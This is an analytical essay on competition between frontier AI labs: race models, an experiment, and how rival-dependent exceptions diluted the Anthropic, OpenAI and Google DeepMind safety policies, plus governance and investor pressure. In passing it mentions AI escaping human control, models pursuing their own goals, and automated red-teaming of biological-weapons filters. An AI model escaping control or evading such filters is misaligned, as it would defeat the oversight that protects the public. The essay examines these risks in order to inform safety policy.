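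Suppose, for example, that tests are perfect and each product has a 55% chance of being unsafe. A safe product earns 1 in each period, an unsafe one costs 1, and both periods count equally. Releasing early then loses 0.10 on average and reveals no faults that testing would miss, so the two firms together would do better to wait. But an early firm gains an advantage if both products are safe. If the first mover keeps 90% of the market and the products' risks have a correlation of 0.5, that advantage is worth about 0.13. This exceeds the expected loss of 0.10, so each firm releases early whatever the other does.

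If the risks are independent, it is less likely that both products are safe, and the advantage falls to about 0.08. Each firm then waits if it expects the other to wait, but releases if it expects the other to release, because the two would split the first-period loss and each would bear only 0.05. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out. If the first mover keeps only 70% of the market, the advantage drops to 0.04 and both firms wait.

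A careful company could do the most good in the middle case. If it could convince its rival that it would wait, the rival would have no reason to hurry. In the first case the rival would release anyway, so stopping it would take something like liability rules, a smaller first-mover advantage or direct regulation.

Competition can also cause too much delay. If tests are poor and the products are similar, each firm may wait for the other to try its product on the public first. If the danger is high enough, neither firm releases early. This offers limited reassurance, because the model assumes that a firm can withdraw a dangerous product and limit the harm to one period. That assumption fits a faulty chatbot much better than an AI that has escaped human control.

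### How people play a race game

Experiments on this are rare. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online, paired them as rival technology companies, and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more that round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player in front at the end won a prize worth £2, which tied players split.

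The more often a player chose Unsafe, the higher their risk of losing everything, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Only players who won or tied the race faced this risk. Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in each of the other two. Before the experiment, the researchers had predicted that the 60% and 90% groups would differ and that people's general attitude to risk would matter, but the results supported neither prediction.

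They then looked for other patterns and found that the best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's last move. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high in the most detailed analysis and 2.3 times as high in a simpler one.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it lost significance when each player's first-round choice was excluded. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the pattern was slightly reversed. It's plausible that laggards take more risks, but this experiment provides only modest support for that.

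The finding about rivals is more useful because it applies in both directions. People were more likely to play Safe after a rival had, as a race to the top roughly requires. But the researchers warn that these associations don't prove that one move caused the next. A company board also has much more at stake than £2, and the game left out the central feature of an AI disaster, which is that it would harm the losers too.

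### What a careful entrant has to change

A toy case shows how much influence a careful entrant would need. It is an illustration with invented numbers. There are n equal firms, and each chooses a speed x between 0 and 1. A firm's chance of winning is its speed divided by the total speed of all firms. If it wins, it causes a disaster with a probability equal to its speed. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and any disaster costs every firm D. The expected payoff of firm i is therefore

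[xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) − D × Σxⱼ²] ÷ Σxⱼ.

Each firm chooses the speed that makes this as large as possible. Setting the derivative with respect to xᵢ to zero, and then making all speeds equal, gives

x = (n − 1) ÷ (n − 1 + n(1 + D)).

All firms go at speed x, so x is also the risk of disaster. With D = 1, this risk is 20% for two firms, 25% for three and 27% for four. A firm with no competitors would go as slowly as it could.

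The payoffs follow much the same pattern as in the Chicago model. Each firm expects to gain 0.20 with two firms and nothing with three, and to lose 0.09 with four. A firm that left the four-way race would expect to lose more, 0.25, because it would still be exposed to the risk from the other three, so it stays in.

Now suppose two firms are racing at 0.20 and a third enters to improve safety. The table gives the results for D = 1.

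| What the entrant does | Entrant's speed | Speed of the other two | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out | – | 0.20 | 20% |
| Races like the others | 0.25 | 0.25 | 25% |
| Commits to half their speed | 0.11 | 0.22 | 20% |
| Commits to about a quarter of their speed | 0.05 | 0.21 | 19% |
| Races, but gets the others to slow down | 0.25 | 0.16 | 20% |

An entrant achieves little just by going slowly. The other two firms speed up a little in response to any entrant, and even the entrant's best choice of speed lowers the risk by less than one percentage point. An entrant racing at 0.25 has to get the other two to slow to 0.16 to offset the risk it adds, which is about a third slower than they would otherwise go and a fifth slower than before it entered. It could also try to make every firm care more about avoiding a disaster. The risk returns to 20% if all three put the harm from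 a disaster at 1.67 instead of 1.

Sharing safety techniques is less effective than one might hope, because firms can use the added safety to move faster. Suppose the entrant discovers a method that halves the risk at any given speed and gives it to everyone. In the toy case, all three firms double their speed and the risk returns to exactly 25%. This result is extreme because danger is the only limit on speed in the toy case.

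A more detailed model suggests that more productive safety research keeps most of its benefit even when labs respond by speeding up. In Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, labs divide their computing power between capability research, safety and customers while they compete for a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. Gan takes the main numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, in which three labs racing at full speed run a 75% risk of catastrophe. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept the same speed, the risk would fall to 63%. Because they go faster, it falls only to 66%. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research even favours pacing, because firms that keep level with it can then grow faster without danger.

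Restraint by one lab lowers the risk less in Gan's model. If one of the three nearly stops its capability research, the others cut theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. The same limit applied to all three would bring it to 6%. With only two labs, both racing, the risk is 53%, so it is no lower with a third lab that hardly races than without one. This comparison is rough because Gan gives each lab a smaller share of the total danger when there are more of them.

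These figures depend on the level of danger and the speed of racing that Gan assumes, from which Gan calculates how strong the competition must be. If the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%, a common limit lowers it by 21 percentage points instead of 69. The ranking, which puts a common limit far ahead of restraint by a single lab, is more believable than the numbers.

The models differ on how rivals respond to a careful firm. Rivals speed up slightly in the toy case, slow down somewhat in Gan's model, and slow down in the Chicago model if the firm's commitment is credible. Polborn's earlier paper, *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025), reaches a more pessimistic result for a technology that gives a strong advantage to the most reckless developer. It finds that in any equilibrium without randomised choices, all players adopt the same level of safety, even if some care more about catastrophe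 than others. A careful company would then have to become as careless as its rivals. In the closest real case, OpenAI sped up, fast-tracking a chatbot in 2022 after hearing about Anthropic's, but this is only one case.

Entry looks much better if the careful firm takes a place that another company would have filled. In the toy case, three ordinary racers produce a 25% risk, and replacing one of them with an entrant that commits to half its rivals' speed lowers the risk to 20%. So the argument for a company like Anthropic depends partly on how many frontier developers there would have been without it, which nobody knows. It also depends on the company staying slow, which its investors may not accept, because at half speed its chance of winning is one in five instead of one in three.

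### Whether it is a race at all

Most of these models assume that a firm gains by going faster, at least up to a point. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Katja Grace, who writes for the AI Impacts blog, questions whether that is true of advanced AI. Many groups are trying to build AI fast, but Grace points out that doing so may not be in their interest. Grace compares them to cities racing their enemies to drag wooden horses through their own gates, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers.

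In an ordinary arms race, one side can at least win, but Grace pointed out in a 2023 essay for Time that the winner of an AI race might be the AI. Whether speeding up is worthwhile depends on how much safety a slower pace adds, how bad it is to come second, and how much the danger grows when another party speeds up. Grace also imagines a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person decides to sprint because he thinks he can do it more carefully than Bob, who might run anyway, and a careful developer entering the AI race reasons in an uncomfortably similar way.

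A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, turns the objection into a calculation. Two sides can each build superintelligence or pause. If either builds, there is a probability p of a disaster that costs both sides D, and otherwise the winner gains W. When the other side pauses, building pays only if (1 − p)W is greater than pD. A side that trusts the other to pause will therefore pause too when

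p > W ÷ (W + D).

If a disaster is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and Amodei and Elon Musk have both publicly given estimates of at least that much. Below the threshold, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by building, no matter what the other does. Above it, the game is a "stag hunt", in which each side prefers to pause if it is sure the other will too. Both sides still build if they don't trust each other, but neither would gain by breaking an agreement the other was keeping.

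The threshold depends on what leaders want. One reader objected that a leader who expects superintelligence to save them from ageing and death might value winning enormously, which would raise the threshold. The calculation also assumes that two racing builders are no more dangerous than one building alone. This assumption favours racing. If a second builder does add to the risk, as Grace suggests it might, pausing can be the better choice even when the other side builds.

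Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* gives two conditions under which AI development would be a race. If someone worked out how to align AI, we would want them to finish ahead of companies that didn't care about alignment. And if AI began to improve itself very quickly, a lead of a few months could become decisive. The first gives a careful developer a reason to race only once it has an alignment method that its rivals lack or won't use. The second makes winning more valuable but doesn't make the AI any safer. Dung and a co-author argue in *Against Racing to AGI* that supporters of racing underestimate the risks, overestimate the private benefits and neglect the alternatives.

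In the toy case, some speed is always better than none, so Grace's objection doesn't prove that developers would do best to stop. But the best speed falls steeply as disaster becomes worse. With D = 9, three firms choose about 0.06 instead of 0.25, even without an agreement. Company leaders who say that a disaster would be far worse than winning would be good should, by their own account, want to go much more slowly than a plain race would suggest. A rival's speed doesn't justify their own unless they can also show that going faster themselves makes a disaster less likely, or that coming second would be nearly as bad as the disaster.

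## How rivals' behaviour entered company safety policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published policies that promise precautions if their models become dangerous. All three policies have contained competitor clauses, which make a duty depend on what rival developers do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) came first, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic has revised the RSP eight times and published each version, so readers can follow how its duties came to depend on rivals' behaviour.

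### If-then commitments

The early RSP consisted mainly of if-then commitments, which required the company to take a particular precaution if a model had a particular dangerous ability. The company could make these commitments without predicting when the ability would appear.

1. Anthropic names a capability threshold, such as a model that could significantly help someone with a science degree make a biological weapon.
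2. It tests its models to find out whether any of them is close to the threshold.
3. If a model has reached the threshold, Anthropic must apply a stricter set of safeguards, known as an AI Safety Level (ASL).
4. If those safeguards aren't ready, Anthropic must pause training and release until they are.

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy included a safety margin so that tests would give a warning before a model became dangerous. Anthropic tested whenever a model's "effective compute" (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold. The tests were meant to give that warning while the threshold was still a sixfold increase away, so a model that had just passed should not have crossed it before the next test.

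In practice, Anthropic couldn't measure the sixfold margin with any confidence. Its page of policy updates lists several shortfalls from the first year (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic had not designed its tests in one area to establish the margin, some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and one round of testing finished three days late. Version 2.0 of the policy dropped the fixed margin.

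The mechanism did produce results in May 2025, when Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that its models were too weak to help with biological weapons. It activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which filtered users' questions and the model's answers and tightened security around model weights. The safeguards were ready, so Anthropic didn't have to pause. Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the latest rewrite of the policy, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company would not have made its models so resistant to misuse without something very like the RSP.

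### What Anthropic changed

The table compares the texts on four points.

| | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to pause | If required safeguards are missing | If required safeguards are missing | Only in two situations defined by rivals' progress or safety | As in 3.0, but Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases |
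| Threshold for AI autonomy or AI research | A model that can copy itself and operate alone | A model that speeds up AI research, later split into two levels | A model that could fit two years of AI progress into one | Models that could replace all research staff, or AI progress at double speed because of automation |
| Who reviews | The board approves tests in advance | Internal critics and outside experts comment on assessments | Executives decide, with outside review required in narrow cases | Anthropic's trust can also request outside review and must approve the reviewers |
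| If a rival goes ahead | Anthropic may loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency" | Anthropic may lower safeguards if a rival nears a threshold without equivalent ones | Anthropic makes no general promise to go beyond its basic safeguards alone | As in 3.0 |

Some of the loosening came well before 2026. In version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy, a model that could copy itself and operate on its own automatically triggered stricter safeguards. Version 2.0 turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" that led only to more testing and faster preparation. Under the test for dilution, this removed a stop condition. Anthropic explained that it no longer thought such abilities, at the level it had first considered, required ASL-3. Version 2.0 also added a new condition, the threshold for AI research.

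Version 2.0 also replaced tests fixed in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. This made the condition vaguer, though perhaps more accurate, since a fixed test can miss a new danger or be triggered by a harmless ability. In version 2.1, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. That promise would have forced Anthropic to define later stop conditions, though it wasn't one itself. ASL-4 and above remained largely undefined.

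In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic made a small change to its safety policy in version 2.2. ASL-3 security already did not have to stop highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the new version extended that exemption to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that misuse by large numbers of people was a bigger danger than theft by a few employees. Although this argument is reasonable, the change still counts as dilution because Anthropic removed part of the security requirement just as ASL-3 took effect.

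Version 3.0 went much further. Anthropic dropped the general duty to pause and moved its most demanding safeguards, including security strong enough to resist theft by states, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It still promised to maintain ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals did. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic weakened only its commitments about future safeguards, not any safeguard already in place.

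### The exception for rivals

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's safety policy already had an exception for rivals' behaviour, but a very narrow one. As quoted by Williams and Freund, it allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The example was a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, in a situation where AI could help with the defence.

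In the second version, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would meanwhile make a serious case to the US government for regulation. The condition did not require an emergency, so an ordinary competitor with somewhat weaker safety practices could meet it.

The wider exception clearly diluted the policy, because a rival's conduct could now release Anthropic from its duty to pause. It came in version 2.0, 16 months before version 3.0, which drew much of the criticism. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the most notable changes in version 2.0 at length but doesn't mention the exception.

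The concept of responsible scaling policies included exceptions of this kind from early on. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, developed the concept in 2023 with Karnofsky, who did not yet work at Anthropic. In its introductory post, METR suggested that developers might keep scaling if rivals' progress was unacceptably dangerous and every other way of preventing it had failed. But a company using the exception would have to warn its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

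Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, the company must publish an analysis of its rivals if it judges the risk across the industry to be high and justifies going ahead partly by the risks that those rivals create anyway. It must also explain the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison with rivals plays a major role in the decision, the analysis needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

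### Appendix A, clause by clause

Anthropic's remaining duties to delay are in Appendix A of version 3.0, "Commitments Related to Competitors". The appendix has three clauses, preceded by a warning that Anthropic will often lack the information to know whether a clause applies and will have to use its judgment.

**Anthropic in the lead.** This clause applies if Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model (roughly, one that could double the pace of AI progress) and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

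The clause commits Anthropic to using its lead to improve safety, as a safety-first race strategy requires. Its weakness is that a rival's progress ends the duty, even if the model is no safer than before. The leading American companies are so close in the race that a complete stop could end within weeks. The duty also applies only once Anthropic has clear evidence of its lead, so the company can go ahead while it is unsure.

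If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it must match or exceed their overall protection and delay until it can. Good conduct by rivals creates this duty, much as a rival's success did in OpenAI's Charter, but a single careless competitor can prevent it from arising. If there were four competitors and Anthropic had an independent 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each, it would have the evidence for all four only 41% of the time.

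General upleveling requires Anthropic to make "a significant effort" to match a competitor's safeguard if it is significantly better than Anthropic's own and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost. Williams and Freund welcome this as support for a race to the top. Anthropic adds that it won't necessarily delay anything in this case, so the commitment isn't a stop condition.

None of the clauses requires a delay when a careless rival is close behind or when Anthropic can't tell how careful its rivals are. These are probably the most likely situations, and the old duty to pause covered them, at least until the 2024 exception. Karnofsky sees Appendix A as a signal of intentions with few benefits and few drawbacks, and he doubts that companies can know enough about each other's safeguards to make firm promises about them.

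In version 3.1, Anthropic added that it was free to pause in other cases too and would strongly consider doing so. It called this a clarification, which seems right, since a company can be more careful than its policy requires. Anthropic used this kind of freedom in November 2026, when it announced a six-week delay to its next frontier model, with a possible extension if safety work fell short (CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026)).

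### When the threshold arrived

The duties in Appendix A depend on what "highly capable" means, and Anthropic has struggled to define it. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* used a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. This could mean either twice as much progress or twice as much work from each researcher, and version 3.1 specified progress. Under version 3.4 (2026), the threshold is met if models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of progress doubles, probably because of automation, in a way that suggests further acceleration. If an ordinary year multiplies effective compute by 9, a year at double speed multiplies it by 9 × 9, or 81.

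The July revision excludes one important case. Suppose new ideas became harder to find, so that progress would have fallen to half its former speed without AI, and AI tools brought it back to normal. AI would then account for half of all progress, but the threshold would not be met. Anthropic argues that a steady trend gives no strong reason to expect runaway acceleration, which it wants the threshold to detect. That makes sense, but the exclusion is still a mild form of dilution because Appendix A applies in fewer cases.

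Anthropic soon stated that it had met the threshold even under the narrower definition. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the statement from an amendment to the company's share prospectus dated 10 November 2026. Anthropic based it on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, in the documentation for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had concluded with some uncertainty that this particular model had not met the threshold.

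The first half of the clause on being in the lead now arguably applies, since Anthropic expects to build such models. The second half probably doesn't, because OpenAI is too close for Anthropic to have clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic would also struggle to show that every such competitor has strong safeguards. If this reading is right, the company has reached the most serious threshold in its policy without having to delay. Under the second version of the RSP, it would have had to meet a higher standard of safeguards, pause, or openly rely on its exception for rivals. On 2 December Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current.

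### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework links capabilities to safeguards. In the April 2025 version, a model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development too. That version also added a clause allowing OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

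This is dilution, because a careless rival can now release OpenAI from part of its duty. The clause does have more conditions than Anthropic's 2024 exception, and the public announcement is especially useful because outsiders can see from it when OpenAI is using the clause. But the condition about overall risk is weaker than it sounds, because it gets easier to meet the worse the rival behaves. Suppose a rival's unprotected model already helps 90 of every 100 people who want to do some kind of serious harm. If OpenAI removed its own protections, it could add at most 10 more. If the rival's model helped only 20, OpenAI could add up to 80.

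Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "Critical Capability Levels" as its thresholds. In the February 2025 version, the company argued that some safeguards benefit society much less unless all relevant developers apply them. It described these as recommendations for the industry and said that its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. This is the broadest of the three clauses because it specifies no triggering event or steps the company must take first. A year later, Anthropic similarly separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry.

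If a careless rival were close behind, none of the three companies would definitely have to stop. OpenAI would have to stay somewhat safer than the rival and announce any change. Anthropic would have to maintain ASL-3 and publish its reasoning. Google DeepMind would have the most freedom under its own policy.

### The case for dropping the duty to pause

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for rewriting its safety policy as version 3.0: evidence about dangerous capabilities was ambiguous, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and a company could hardly meet the requirements at the higher levels alone. Models had begun to pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic couldn't show that the risk was low. But passing these tests didn't prove that the risk was high, and laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the trials ended. According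 to Karnofsky, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence of high risk nine months after activating ASL-3.

Karnofsky describes a "grey zone" in which a company can't prove its models are safe but is still far from being able to prove to anyone else that they are dangerous. He expects that in the present political climate, pausing on entering this zone would look like a false alarm and help competitors raise money and recruit. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also defended the change, arguing that stopping alone might not make the world safer.

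The models of competition partly support this argument but don't settle it. In Gan's model, one lab's restraint is a poor substitute for a common limit, but it still lowers the risk of catastrophe. Karnofsky thinks a lone pause could be right in some future circumstances, but considers them too hard to define for a public promise. He has a document describing them, but it is private, so outsiders can't hold Anthropic to those conditions.

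Karnofsky also argues that setting rigid thresholds years in advance was a mistake. The higher levels were widely understood to require protection against theft by state-backed attackers. The research institute RAND considers its highest level of such security "currently not possible", and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to be ready in time without pausing, possibly for years, or putting so much effort into security that it would amount to a pause. Staff had worked urgently towards ASL-3 because it was difficult but possible, but he found that they lacked this urgency when they turned to ASL-4.

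Worse, in Karnofsky's view, the duty to pause put pressure on the risk assessments themselves. If Anthropic found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to stop, which would do the company serious harm. It therefore had a strong incentive to find that the model hadn't crossed the threshold. Karnofsky doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions, but he says he felt the pressure.

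On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Crossing that threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its safety policy removed both the threshold and the duty. Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for a year, so the timing doesn't prove that Anthropic was avoiding the duty. The change still meets the test for dilution, because it removed a condition that was close to applying.

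A company could also relieve such pressure without removing the consequence, by letting someone outside the company decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Karnofsky objected that few organisations had the expertise, could safely see the secrets and had no close ties to Anthropic's staff. That was a fair description of early 2026, but it is a reason to build up such organisations rather than leave the decision with the company permanently.

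### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Mowshowitz and Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, criticised Anthropic because other people had relied on its promise. A recruit could reasonably have chosen Anthropic over a competitor because of it, and a lawmaker could have seen less need for a legal duty. Other developers had modelled their policies on the RSP, and Williams and Freund worry that some will now weaken their commitments without adding anything in return.

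Anthropic's defenders can point out that the RSP's text always allowed the company to revise it and always included some exception based on rivals' behaviour. But Anthropic had described the RSP as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. According to Williams and Freund, many people believed the duty to pause was binding, and Anthropic failed to correct them. Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for this impression. He regrets that people came to see the policy as a "sacred cow", and says he would have favoured a far less ambitious first version if he had expected this.

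The accusation is strongest for anyone who relied on version 1.0, whose exception was so narrow that competition alone could hardly have triggered it. It is weaker for readers of the second version who read the footnote containing the wider exception. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic had not yet gone ahead with a high-risk system when it made the change. If so, it withdrew the promise before having to keep it. That is better than secretly breaking it, but makes little difference to someone who had already acted on the promise.

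Some critics were more troubled by Anthropic's attitude to regulation. Williams and Freund argue that if competition prevents any company from being careful alone, Anthropic should push much harder for rules that bind everyone. A commenter on Karnofsky's post had expected the company to weaken its commitments, but was sadder to see Karnofsky, like Amodei, avoid responsibility for government action. Amodei's autumn 2026 proposals for legislation answer part of this criticism, though they came months after Anthropic had dropped the duty.

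### Risk Reports and roadmaps

Williams and Freund's first reaction to version 3.0 was "rather negative", mainly because removing the duty to pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a believable warning because it would have required a sacrifice from the company. They doubt that a report admitting high risk while justifying a release would have the same effect. They became more positive after studying the new duties to publish information.

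They see three options that Anthropic had: pause as promised, keep the promise but use its exception when the time came, or drop the promise openly. They prefer dropping it openly to using the exception, which would have tempted the company to play down how much risk it was adding. But they also suggest that Anthropic could have given up the general duty to pause and still made smaller promises that didn't depend on rivals, such as a minimum budget for safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability.

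The main gain is the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. It covers all publicly released models and internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) breaks its case on misaligned models into separate claims that critics can challenge one at a time, such as the claim that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It also includes sections on the argument's limits and Claude's review of the assessment.

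The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists nonbinding goals for security, alignment and safeguards, and Anthropic grades its own progress. Some evidence suggests that the goals motivate work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that in October 2026 the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters, almost three months before the target date. The goal was for the system to do at least as well as all the participants in the company's public bug bounty combined. However, missing a goal would only have embarrassed the company, so the roadmap motivates work as the old policy did but does not replace that policy's duty to stop.

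Outside review is still limited. Anthropic must arrange it when a report covers a highly capable model and is so heavily redacted that readers can't judge its conclusions. Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review and must approve the reviewers. Version 3.4, however, lets Anthropic share the full report with as few as 200 employees instead of all staff with ordinary clearance, although it had counted on its staff to object if the public version was misleading. These changes affect who could notice dilution, but they aren't dilution themselves because they don't affect a stop condition.

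METR's work with Anthropic has already shown that an outside reviewer can add to a company's own risk assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought that the models might already have crossed the company's threshold for AI research. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, though on the basis of future models. For the wider study behind this review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw extensive private data and could publish their main conclusions freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster.

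## Investors, ownership and staff inside the companies

A company that writes its own safety policy can also rewrite it, so whether a stop condition stays in place depends on who holds power inside the company. Investors supply the money and expect a return. Anthropic and OpenAI have both set up unusual legal structures to limit investors' influence, and both employ people who took the job because they worry about the technology.

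### From training costs to release decisions

Frontier developers pay for chips and data centres long before they know what the resulting models will earn. Investors fund this spending because they expect growth, which depends on selling access to better models. The upfront spending, the investors' expectations and the need to sell better models can each weaken a stop condition.

Investors have the most leverage while a company is raising money. After OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman in November 2023, investors balked at nonprofit control, according to Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*. OpenAI then planned to remove that control. Fortune reported that the company had to finish restructuring by the end of 2025 to secure all of a $40 billion funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank. The nonprofit kept control, under conditions agreed with the attorneys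 general of California and Delaware. As far as these reports show, investors objected to control by the nonprofit, which could have enforced a safety promise, but didn't ask OpenAI to delete any such promise.

Once a company has the money, it signs long contracts for computing power, which it then needs revenue to pay for. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. At that rate, its compute commitments of roughly $800 billion equal about twelve years of revenue, so they make sense only if revenue keeps growing very fast. Mowshowitz describes the company's growth of 45% in three months as disappointing. Its adjusted operating margin was 11%, so losing about a ninth of its revenue would have eliminated the profit if costs had stayed the same.

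A company in this position has good reason to write conditions that will rarely apply. Its plans may even depend on crossing one of its own safety thresholds. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it can't. Automated AI research is also the most serious threshold in Anthropic's safety policy.

Anthropic can still afford to pause for several months, but a pause of several years would be much harder with compute bills rising. It had $131 billion on hand when it filed for its IPO, and its listing on 19 November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its operating costs in the third quarter were about $15 billion, so the $131 billion alone could have covered roughly two years at that level without any revenue.

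By the time executives decide whether to release a model, the company has already paid to train it. They can estimate fairly well how much revenue they would lose by waiting, but they often have no comparable estimate of the danger, as in the "grey zone" that Karnofsky described. This makes it tempting to release the model when they are unsure whether it is safe.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern about AI is genuine but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions, because he "is not worried enough to delay going public". The listing alone doesn't prove this, since a company with a safety-first race strategy needs money to stay at the front. Anthropic also delayed its next model in the same month, though only by six weeks.

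### Anthropic's trust and its founders

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance profit against its public purpose. This duty allows directors to accept a costly delay but doesn't require them to. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over this balance. Before Anthropic became a listed company, they would have needed to hold 2% of its shares together, worth $30 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that investors expected, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Now that it is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough. This makes the duty much easier to enforce, including for shareholders who think Anthropic is giving up too much profit.

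Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to give the public interest more weight. Its five seats are for trustees who have no financial stake in the company and elect their own successors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), a special share lets the trust elect and remove four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders jointly hold another special share with 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the other three directors. Public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote, according to the prospectus, as quoted in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

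Investors therefore can't vote out a cautious board, but it is less clear that the trust could stop a dangerous release. Anthropic gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*) that he had seen no explicit requirement to leave such a decision to the board. If trustees thought a model was too dangerous, they would have to persuade their chosen directors to intervene, or replace them, which could easily take longer than releasing the model.

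*Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), says the trust gets advance notice of some actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. A Wall Street Journal article, published in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), says the trust can block major decisions. But the article also reported, four days before Anthropic filed its prospectus, that the trust's terms were still undisclosed.

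The trust's majority has also been less solid than it looks. In early October, loops noted that one of the trust's four board seats had been empty since a director resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by others, with the chief executive able to break a tie. The trustees could have restored their majority at any time by filling the seat.

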